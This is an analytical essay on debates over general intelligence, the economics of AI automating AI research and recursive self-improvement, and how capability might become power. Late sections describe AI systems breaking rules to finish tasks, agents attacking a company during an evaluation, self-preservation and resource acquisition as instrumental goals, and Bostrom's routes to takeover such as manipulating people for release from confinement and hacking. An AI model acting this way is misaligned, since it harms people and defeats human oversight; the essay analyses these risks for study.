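1. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each is either on or off.
2. The brain can then receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns from that eye.
3. To recognise something, such as a face, the brain has to answer "yes" to some patterns and "no" to the rest. Each way of assigning the answers is a different function, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions.
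4. A brain can compute only a minute fraction of them.

Two fibres give 4 patterns and 16 functions, and five give 32 patterns and about 4.3 billion functions. To check step 4, suppose a brain can store 10^15 bits. It can then represent at most 2^(10^15) functions, whereas the corresponding exponent for a million fibres is 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030. A 10^15-bit memory couldn't represent every possible function of even 50 fibres, which would take 2^50 bits, slightly more than 10^15.

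The conclusion is correct, but it applies to every physical object. A computer with one bit for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would be too small to compute every such function of 266 fibres. Nearly all of these functions are also patternless lists of yes and no that nobody could describe without writing them out in full. A creature that could learn law, surgery and chess and a creature that could learn none of them would both compute a vanishingly small fraction of the possible functions. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fraction about how general a mind is in any sense that people care about.

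LeCun's count of possible functions doesn't contradict Hassabis either. Hassabis allows the system as much memory as it needs, so in principle it could compute any of those functions by looking up the answer in a long enough table. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, reply that this misses the point because real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and we feel general only because we can't see our blind spots. That is a fair reply to a claim about unlimited memory, but it shifts the dispute to which tasks matter in practice, which a count of all possible functions can't settle.

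Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet, because being able to run any program doesn't help a system find the right one. A 1980s home computer and the hardware that ran Deep Blue were also approximate Turing machines.

Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is also too strong. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, someone could write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The second program's output is computable, yet the first would get every bit wrong, however much data it was given. Few natural processes depend on a particular program's predictions in this way, so the problem hardly matters in practice, but it means he can't derive his conclusion from the theory of computation alone.

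LeCun's better example is a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the visual cortex, but neurons there connect mostly to their neighbours, which works only if signals from neighbouring points in the scene arrive side by side. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He is probably right, and everyone cares about vision, unlike most of the functions in his calculation.

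Even so, neighbouring points would still tend to be similarly bright. A scientist with enough recordings could use this to work out the order of the fibres, and an engineer could build a device to undo the shuffle. People often get round the fixed parts of their brains in this way. People also designed the $30 gadget that beats us at chess, which LeCun cites as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

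### Learning quickly instead of knowing everything

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. A system would have this intelligence if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It wouldn't have to be good at everything from the start. They propose measuring this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills.

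They argue that a definition of AGI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject the usual definitions for falling short of this. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But the definition is a scale, and one agent can be higher on it than another even though none can reach the top. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it describes the abilities of a well-educated adult as general. This is an objection to the word "general", and using a different word wouldn't change any system's score.

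Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation on limited resources. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over an endless list of tasks, the share for each one approaches zero. They conclude that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. This is persuasive for tasks with little in common, but many tasks may share skills. Suppose each of 100 jobs requires 10 units of training, 8 of which teach skills every job needs, such as reading. A hundred separate specialists would need 1,000 units, while a single system that learned the shared skills once would need 8 + 100 × 2 = 208. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other in training, and that others interfere. Their resource argument for specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap.

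They also allow a large system to contain specialised parts and send each problem to the right one. This design matters to an engineer, but it would matter much less to someone the system was trying to outwit, because that person would face the same abilities whether they came from one network or a hundred.

For risk, the main difference between this proposal and general intelligence is how long the system takes to learn. A system that can exceed humans at any human task after practice will eventually meet the usual definition of superintelligence in the fields it has practised. The difference is negligible if it can master a field in an hour, but if it needs a year and a specially prepared dataset, people would have some warning and could withhold the data. Copying would weaken this protection, since a thousand copies could study a thousand occupations at once. Goldfeder and colleagues set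 no minimum speed, so their definition covers both cases.

Speed of learning isn't a single quantity either. System A might learn a language in 1 day and a laboratory technique in 100 days, while system B takes 10 days for each.

| Way of combining the two tasks | System A | System B | Faster learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of days | 50.5 | 10 | B |
| Geometric mean of the days | 10 | 10 | Neither |
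| Average number of skills learned per day | 0.505 | 0.1 | A |

Someone also has to decide which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues say they leave a precise definition of "utility" to others. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argued in *Unsocial Intelligence* that no definition of AGI can avoid such choices, because "intelligence" both describes behaviour and praises it. The choice also affects judgments of risk, since a list of economically valuable tasks might leave out deception, which anyone assessing a system's dangers would want to include.

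### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment, but they keep the term "general intelligence". They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. General intelligence therefore comes in degrees. Apes presumably have it even though they spell badly, and people have it even though nearly all their plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

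However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think these degrees form a single scale. To give a system one score, someone would have to list the types of task, weight them and choose a formula. One such scheme might give an intelligence level of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some fields, worse than people in others, and prone to surprising errors even where it is brilliant.

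Researchers can alter a photograph in ways that no person would notice and make an image classifier misidentify what it shows. Critics of AI often treat such errors as proof that a system isn't really intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors with optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to patterns in the image data that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object equally to enthusiasts inferring broad abilities from a high score on an IQ test.

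This seems right about isolated errors, but an opponent may be able to exploit the same error repeatedly. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a weakness that another program had discovered. The Go program was still far better than any professional playing normally. A flaw like this doesn't show that a system is weak overall, but people who know about it could use it to win.

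Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that a lopsided system is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from a brain. But working differently only makes a different profile of abilities likely, and that profile need not include any human advantage. If people score 5 on each of two tasks and an AI scores 40 and 8, its profile is very unlike ours and it still beats us at both. They do draw a useful warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider. Anyone who expects AI to become human-like before it becomes superhuman may miss the danger, because there may never be a human-like stage.

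They say that a single scale loses a great deal of information when abilities correlate weakly. In language models, scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, so one number preserves more information than their argument suggests, at least about the abilities that the benchmarks test.

### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers often read the same results differently because they disagree about what intelligence is. Realists think it is one universal capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common standard for ranking them.

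| Subject | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do better on many tests | Models are approaching a general intelligence | Developers have become good at optimising for those tests |
| A new ability seems to appear suddenly | The model has made a real leap in reasoning | Pass-or-fail scoring has hidden gradual progress |
| A model fails at planning or common sense | More training or a missing component should fix it | The failure reflects a deep difference from human thought |
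| The main risk from AI | A superintelligent agent with its own goals | Separate harms from separate uses, such as bias in criminal justice, misinformation and lost jobs |

Oldenburg and colleagues are right that a test score alone fits both views. But the first three rows also contain testable predictions. If failures at common sense come from a deep mismatch, they should persist as models improve, yet GPT-4 solved the kind of simple counting problem that GPT-3 got wrong. If intelligence is one capacity, training a model on mathematics should improve it at most other things, but in the experiments with Qwen and Gemma it often didn't. This evidence doesn't fit either view well in its pure form. Oldenburg and colleagues describe the two views as ends of a spectrum, with many researchers in between.

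The fourth row follows less closely from the other three. A pluralist could still fear a superintelligent agent, because one system could have many separate capacities that all exceed ours. LeCun rejects general intelligence and still expects machines to match people in every domain. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares also deny that intelligence is a simple quantity, and they are among the people most worried about human extinction.

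Strict pluralism has a further difficulty, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If each species can be judged only by how it copes in its own environment, every species that has survived counts as intelligent, and calling one intelligent no longer distinguishes it from the others. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to others. This would help both sides in the debate about risk, because they could test whether a program can get past a bank's security staff even if nobody can rank its intelligence against an octopus's.

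### Would hard problems contain a superintelligence?

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, would rather stop arguing about intelligence. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) complains that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits. Computer scientists can do both for the difficulty of problems.

Adams gives three examples: finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, finding values that make a logical formula true, and choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. These problems are called NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all, and most experts believe that none exists. Adams argues that this limits any possible machine, however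 intelligent. He proposes building barriers around AI from hard problems, as cryptographers use such problems to protect messages.

Adams is wrong that there is no formal definition of intelligence, since Legg and Hutter published one. People have even proved theorems about it, though Leike and Hutter's theorem about the choice of reference machine is a problem for the definition.

The greater difficulty, which Gwern had already raised, is that this kind of hardness concerns the worst case. Suppose there are 100 items to choose from for the bag, each weighing a whole number of kilograms. There are 2^100 possible selections, or about 10^30, but if the bag holds 1,000 kg, a computer can find the best one by filling in a table of about 100,000 entries, one for each combination of item number and weight limit. The problem becomes hard when the weights have very many digits. Goldfeder and colleagues,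 who are critical of AGI, similarly argue that planning can be intractable in the worst case but still possible in practice.

A dangerous system would also only need to find better solutions than its opponents, not perfect ones, as chess shows. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out who wins from a chess position grows exponentially with the size of the board. No one has proved this for NP-complete problems. Yet chess programs beat every human on an ordinary board without solving the game, because humans can't solve it either.

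Adams's proposal is more convincing for encryption. If a cipher is sound and calculation is the only way to break it, a much cleverer attacker will still fail. But NP-completeness alone doesn't make a cipher sound, because the problem has to be hard for nearly every key a user might choose, not just in the worst case. Attackers also steal keys, exploit faulty software and deceive the people who have access. Hard problems therefore rule out an all-powerful agent and could form part of a real defence, but they don't stop a machine from outperforming people at the many tasks where people also settle for imperfect answers.

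### Perpetual motion and the general vehicle

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thinks physics may supply the missing limit. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), he imagines the car makers of 1925 investing heavily in a race to build a car that needs no fuel. He considers the promise of superintelligence just as silly, although a footnote restricts the comparison to a "superintelligence singularity".

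The link he has in mind is entropy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing information releases heat, so no machine can process information indefinitely without using energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. This rules out an endless explosion of intelligence on a fixed supply of energy, but human brains are far from the limit. A brain uses about 20 watts. If its synapses perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a rough guess, each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about seven million times the minimum for erasing a bit.

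A fuelless car would break a known law of physics, but nobody has found a law that a machine much more capable than people would break, and Lawrence doesn't say that he has. He describes his mathematical work as far from finished and probably containing errors.

Lawrence has also compared AGI to an "artificial general vehicle", which he finds absurd because the right vehicle depends on the journey. No single vehicle is best for flying to Africa, driving to work and getting to the canteen. This is Pinker's "gadgets" argument applied to transport. It works for vehicles because their shape is hard to change, but Aaronson's smartphone example rebuts it for computers. An organisation that owns aeroplanes, cars and shoes can also make all three journeys without a general vehicle.

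### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They cite Davis's review of Bostrom as an example of the criticism. They concede that more hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But, like Alexander, they see no reason for progress to stop near the human level. They say animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans still far outdo chimpanzees.

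The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a large gap in power is impossible because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees climb better than people do and are stronger for their size. In one experiment, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu beat university students at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen, though people later matched him after practising. These abilities don't protect chimpanzees from people who want to clear their forest, just as the roundworms in Gwern's example had no protection from the builders.

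Intelligence may not explain the whole gap. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. Both did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at learning from others and understanding their intentions. Human adults would have done far better than the children, but the result suggests that humans owe much of their power to knowledge they pass on. Our species existed for hundreds of thousands of years before farming began, and hardly anyone thinks our brains improved enough in the last 12,000 years to explain aeroplanes.

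AI systems already learn from humanity's accumulated writing and can copy what they know to one another in moments, so they wouldn't need thousands of years to build up a culture of their own. But learning to accumulate knowledge may have been a step that a species can take only once. Chimpanzees have barely taken it, while people and AI systems both have its benefits, so an AI would need some other advantage, perhaps speed or numbers, to open up a gap of the same size. The comparison with chimpanzees is also a single case, and it may not be typical, since the larger brains of Davis's elephants brought them no such power.

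Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a limit could lie anywhere, but a system that learns by imitating people might level off near the best human examples in its training data. Goldfeder and colleagues note that systems can surpass people without imitation if they have a clear objective and can practise against themselves or in a simulation. AlphaZero did this in chess. A plateau near the human level is therefore more plausible in fields with slow feedback, such as management, than in mathematics or programming.

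## 2025–2026: can skill at AI research be turned into everything else?

The people who built AlphaZero couldn't beat the best players at chess, shogi or Go, but they built a program that did. An AI system that was good at AI research might do the same for other skills. Even if research, driving and persuasion were entirely different abilities with no common quantity behind them, a system that had only the first could still acquire the others. This is the conversion reply to the suitcase objection. I. J. Good's 1965 argument already contained it, as did Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others.

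Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, predicts that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science. The experiments with mathematics and law give some reason to doubt this. But the reply doesn't depend on transfer, because a research system that turned out to be bad at chemistry could still train a second system to be good at it.

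To turn skill at AI research into other skills, a system would need data to learn from, enough computing power, and feedback that distinguishes good work from bad. AlphaZero got its data and feedback by playing against itself. A driving system needs recordings of real roads or a very good simulator. Feedback on management decisions comes slowly. Skill at research doesn't supply these things, though a better researcher might need less of each.

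The reply also assumes that AI systems can become much better at AI research. Most of the economic work since 2025 concerns this assumption.

### A hundred times more thinking

AI research takes thinking, which people or AI systems can supply, and computing power ("compute") for experiments. Suppose AI systems give a laboratory a hundred times more thinking while its compute for experiments stays the same. The effect on its research depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

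Economists usually combine the two inputs with the generalised mean, but they describe the exponent p by the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1 / (1 − p)

If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a laboratory minimizing its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are fairly easy to substitute for each other when σ is above 1, while all research needs them in fixed proportions when σ is 0.

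The table assumes that the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1. The values of σ that are not round numbers come from studies discussed below.

| σ | p | Research output with 100 times more thinking | Limit, however much thinking there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | None |
| 0.89 | −0.12 | 7 | About 300 |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 1 | 1 |

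The effect of σ changes gradually around 1, though debates often treat 1 as the dividing line because there is a limit only below it. At 0.89 the limit is so distant that a laboratory might never notice it, whereas at 0.61 the first hundredfold increase takes the laboratory almost to the limit.

The weights matter too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technological progress in general, sets σ at 1 but gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. A hundredfold increase in thinking then multiplies output by 100^0.7, or about 25.

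### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from AI companies' past behavior. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, including pay, staff numbers and the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In their first model this gives a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking and compute good substitutes.

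Their second model allows for the growing size of AI systems. An idea that works in a small system may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest systems. The model therefore uses the number of such experiments a company can run, and gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

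In this invented example, the same facts support both answers. Suppose pay stays constant, compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and the largest models need 100 times more compute to train. A company responds by using 100 times more compute per researcher. In the first model, compute became 10 times cheaper and the company used 100 times more of it per researcher, so σ is 2. In the second, a full-sized experiment became 10 times more expensive, but the company ran as many per researcher as before, so σ is 0.

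The data aren't enough to tell which model is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and it did. But they had no yearly figures for research compute, so the second model assumes that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

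The first estimate is also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. Under a different calculation it falls to 0.89, which is below the threshold between substitutes and complements, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, extra thinking can't cause runaway progress on a fixed supply of chips, unless each discovery makes the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would have caused it anyway. They find that implausible. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is possible, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. A researcher could get round the limit on chips by learning as much from experiments half the size, and so running twice as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems will be no better at this than people, but it is a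 skill that a good AI researcher might well have.

Later work hasn't produced a firmer estimate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute they give research teams, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

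Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. But he takes these values from earlier models of economic growth and applies them to a different quantity, which is how well research tasks done by AI can replace tasks that only people can do. His model also leaves out compute for experiments.

### From faster code to faster research

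Most of the evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes from the companies that develop AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the companies' disclosures as patchy and voluntary. The first three rows of the table are Anthropic's own figures.

| What changed | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of code that trains a small AI model, after Claude has improved it | About 3 times the original in May 2025, and 52 times in April 2026 | A timer, with checks that the code still worked |
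| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times more in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 | A count of lines |
| Output of research staff, compared with having no AI | About 4 times more in March 2026 | The median guess of 130 employees |
| Answers to the main questions of two unpublished papers | No substantial progress | The authors of those papers |

The 52-fold figure is impressive compared with the work of a skilled person, who needs four to eight hours to make the same code 4 times faster. But Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. As with the car engine, some parts can only be improved so far. Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code running at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

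Anthropic also says that the count of lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below the fourfold estimate. Outsiders have been more critical of such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the staff survey in it was little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. But METR also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that research would speed up greatly before AI systems could do all of it.

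If the fourfold estimate is right, progress has still increased less than fourfold, because the number of experiments hasn't quadrupled too. With equal weights, four times more thinking gives 2.3 times more research at a σ of 2.58, and 1.7 times more at 0.61. Which value is correct therefore makes surprisingly little difference at present, but it would matter far more after a hundredfold increase in thinking.

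In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none at AL5.

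According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time but published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

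Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and nothing else had changed, the same staff could do 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still supervise the tasks it leads. Anthropic says reviewing all the new code has become a bottleneck.

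The last row of the table comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Researchers gave AI agents the central question of each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors judged that the agents had made no substantial progress towards an answer.

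Two papers are a very small sample, and an author may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Still, this test is closer to ordinary research than speeding up a piece of code is, because the agents had no score to maximise.

Agents did much better in another project that Anthropic describes, where people chose the problem and the scoring. The problem was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the strong model's performance under the weak supervisor and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

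Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment directly. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude would probably be useful as a second opinion, but the test gives no reason to let it choose the direction alone.

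So far, a very large gain at one well-defined task has led to a much smaller gain in research overall. The smaller gain is probably real, since engineering takes up a lot of researchers' time. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good questions, because people could spend their time choosing them and direct far more work. If choosing takes 5% of the time and everything else becomes instant, the same people could direct 20 times as much work, though they would need the compute to run it all.

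### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, which keeps going only if each neutron leads on average to at least one more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate something similar for AI, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. In outline:

1. A new model scores one point higher on the index, and using it raises research effort by x%.
2. The extra effort improves the efficiency of algorithms by about x%. This is because both research inputs and efficiency have roughly tripled each year.
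3. Each 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model's score.

The next model therefore gains 0.065x points, which is at least one point if x is 15 or more. In that case progress would keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips.

To estimate x, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points lower and appeared in February 2025. There was little evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times more productive, as Anthropic's staff believe, the gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. At that rate, one point of progress leads to only about 0.6 of another, so the reaction isn't self-sustaining.

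Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. If each point brings another 0.6, which brings another 0.36, and so on, every point that comes from new staff and chips eventually becomes 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 points. Progress could be more than twice as fast as without the feedback. This estimate is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is likely an overestimate and staff are only one input to research.

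The average may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain in productivity had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 4^(1/8) = 1.19, or 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Tadepalli uses different data and comes closer to the threshold. He objects to models that treat researchers as interchangeable, because they imply that enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. Runaway progress requires both to improve fast enough. If AI could do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output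 at most about sixfold, given his σ of 0.61. If AI could do more and more tasks but never became more efficient, the same chips would have to cover all of them.

He estimates how many times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. He makes the same estimate for the ceiling that the share of tasks sets on research output, such as the sixfold limit in the example. Both estimates have to be above 1. He gets 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This is close to 1 because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. For the ceiling he gets 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he says this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past.

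Tadepalli's estimate of the ceiling ranks research tasks by how long they take a person, and assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Critics of a single scale should dispute this assumption. An experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that an idea is hopeless, while agents that can do days of engineering may miss it. If many short tasks depend on this kind of judgment, AI's share will grow more slowly than he predicts. Still, his estimate would have to be more than three times too high for the true value to be below 1.

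A period of acceleration could also end quickly. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process 52 times more efficient would make training as a whole 1.96 times more efficient, and no further improvement to it could take the total past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations "growth spurts", and expect them because AI will almost certainly be better at improving some parts of training than others.

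### From better algorithms to other skills

Faster AI research wouldn't automatically produce an AI that drives or manages well. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in AI research requires only the narrow ones. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while broad capabilities progressed at their usual pace, held back by a lack of data. The economists consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, and they expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the results, as in software, games and mathematics.

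This is a serious difficulty for the conversion reply, because an AI that is brilliant at AI research could remain narrow for some time. But the usual forms of the suitcase objection don't establish that it would stay narrow. A company whose AI writes excellent software can sell that software and spend the proceeds on chips, driving data or human experts to develop other skills, even if those skills have little in common with programming. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in their model, but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in algorithms. Local opposition has also delayed the supply of compute, and at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

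AI research might also find methods that need much less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with dozens of hours of practice, although only after years of moving around in the world. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on research benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. One such discovery could make many skills easier to learn at once, even if the skills remained unrelated. A manager may still have to wait a year to see whether a decision was good, but a system might need far fewer of those decisions to learn from.

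## From capability to agency and power

A system might gain broad abilities because developers trained it in many fields or because automated research filled the gaps. Critics can still deny that it would be the all-powerful agent people fear. It might have no goals. If it had goals, it might fail to gain power over people who resist it, and any power it gained would have limits. Evidence about whether AI test scores rise together doesn't settle any of these doubts.

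### Skill and goals

In this debate, an agent is something that chooses actions to bring about an outcome and tries others if the first ones fail. Skill alone doesn't make a system an agent. A language model trained only to predict text will continue a burglar's diary as readily as a recipe, without planning to do what either describes. Critics such as Pinker infer that a system will have only the goals somebody builds into it.

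Bostrom could accept much of this, since he doesn't think intelligence determines goals. But developers now build in goals because customers want systems that finish jobs. Software carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. This loop can run for days. Reinforcement learning on such jobs strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, including persistence and finding ways round obstacles, which may include rules.

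Bostrom argues that a capable agent would have a reason to acquire money and computing power and to stay switched on, even if nobody designed it to want power, because these would help with almost any long-term goal. But an agent can have a reason to do something without being disposed to do it. A company can also reward an agent for keeping to a budget and stopping when told, and most human employees pursue their employer's goals without trying to take over the firm. The dispute is therefore about how reliably training teaches agents to respect such limits while doing their jobs. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, reports by METR and OpenAI in August showed that systems trained to complete tasks can take harmful actions that nobody requested.

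An agent that breaks rules to finish an assignment may have no aims that outlast the assignment. Most stories about an AI takeover, however, require a goal that the system pursues for months or years while people try to stop it. But a person, such as a criminal, can supply that goal, and then it makes no difference whether the AI would have wanted anything by itself.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

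In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains how an AI might gain power using six strategically useful tasks rather than a single scale. A system that is good enough at one of these tasks has the corresponding "superpower". He says that if somebody measured a future AI's IQ at 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might be a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving test questions.

| Superpower | Skills | What the system could gain |
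|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research | A more capable version of itself |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, or release from confinement |
| Hacking | Finding flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
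| Technology research | Designing new technologies | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Money for influence and hardware |

Bostrom claims that a system with certain of these superpowers could acquire the rest. Intelligence amplification would be enough, because the system could develop any skill it lacked. Strategizing combined with social manipulation would also be enough, because the system could get human programmers to improve it. He is less sure about the others. An AI might be brilliant at designing molecular machines and hopeless at everything else, or it might need wider skills to interpret requests and cope with malfunctions. He leaves open whether a system could have some superpowers for long without acquiring them all.

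This account allows for the lopsided systems that critics expect. Its weakness is that the table's right-hand column lists what a system would gain if it succeeded, but how often it would succeed depends on the opposition. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes on the chapter, counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that hacks better than any person wouldn't meet this standard if the defenders had an AI that was nearly as good.

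### Tools, trust and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. People in the Stone Age had much the same brains as we do, but modern people are far more powerful because they have better tools and more knowledge. On this view, AI is another such tool, and anyone who worries about a future AI should compare it with people who use AI themselves.

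Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that institutions limit how quickly AI gains influence. Hospitals, courts and banks adopt new methods slowly, and in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption can lag decades behind what the technology can do. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that passed a medical exam would soon run the world's hospitals. It is less reassuring about an AI that breaks into a hospital's computers, because that AI doesn't need the hospital's approval. The comparison with earlier tools is also limited, because a steam engine made its owner more powerful but could do nothing without him, whereas an AI agent can use other tools by itself.

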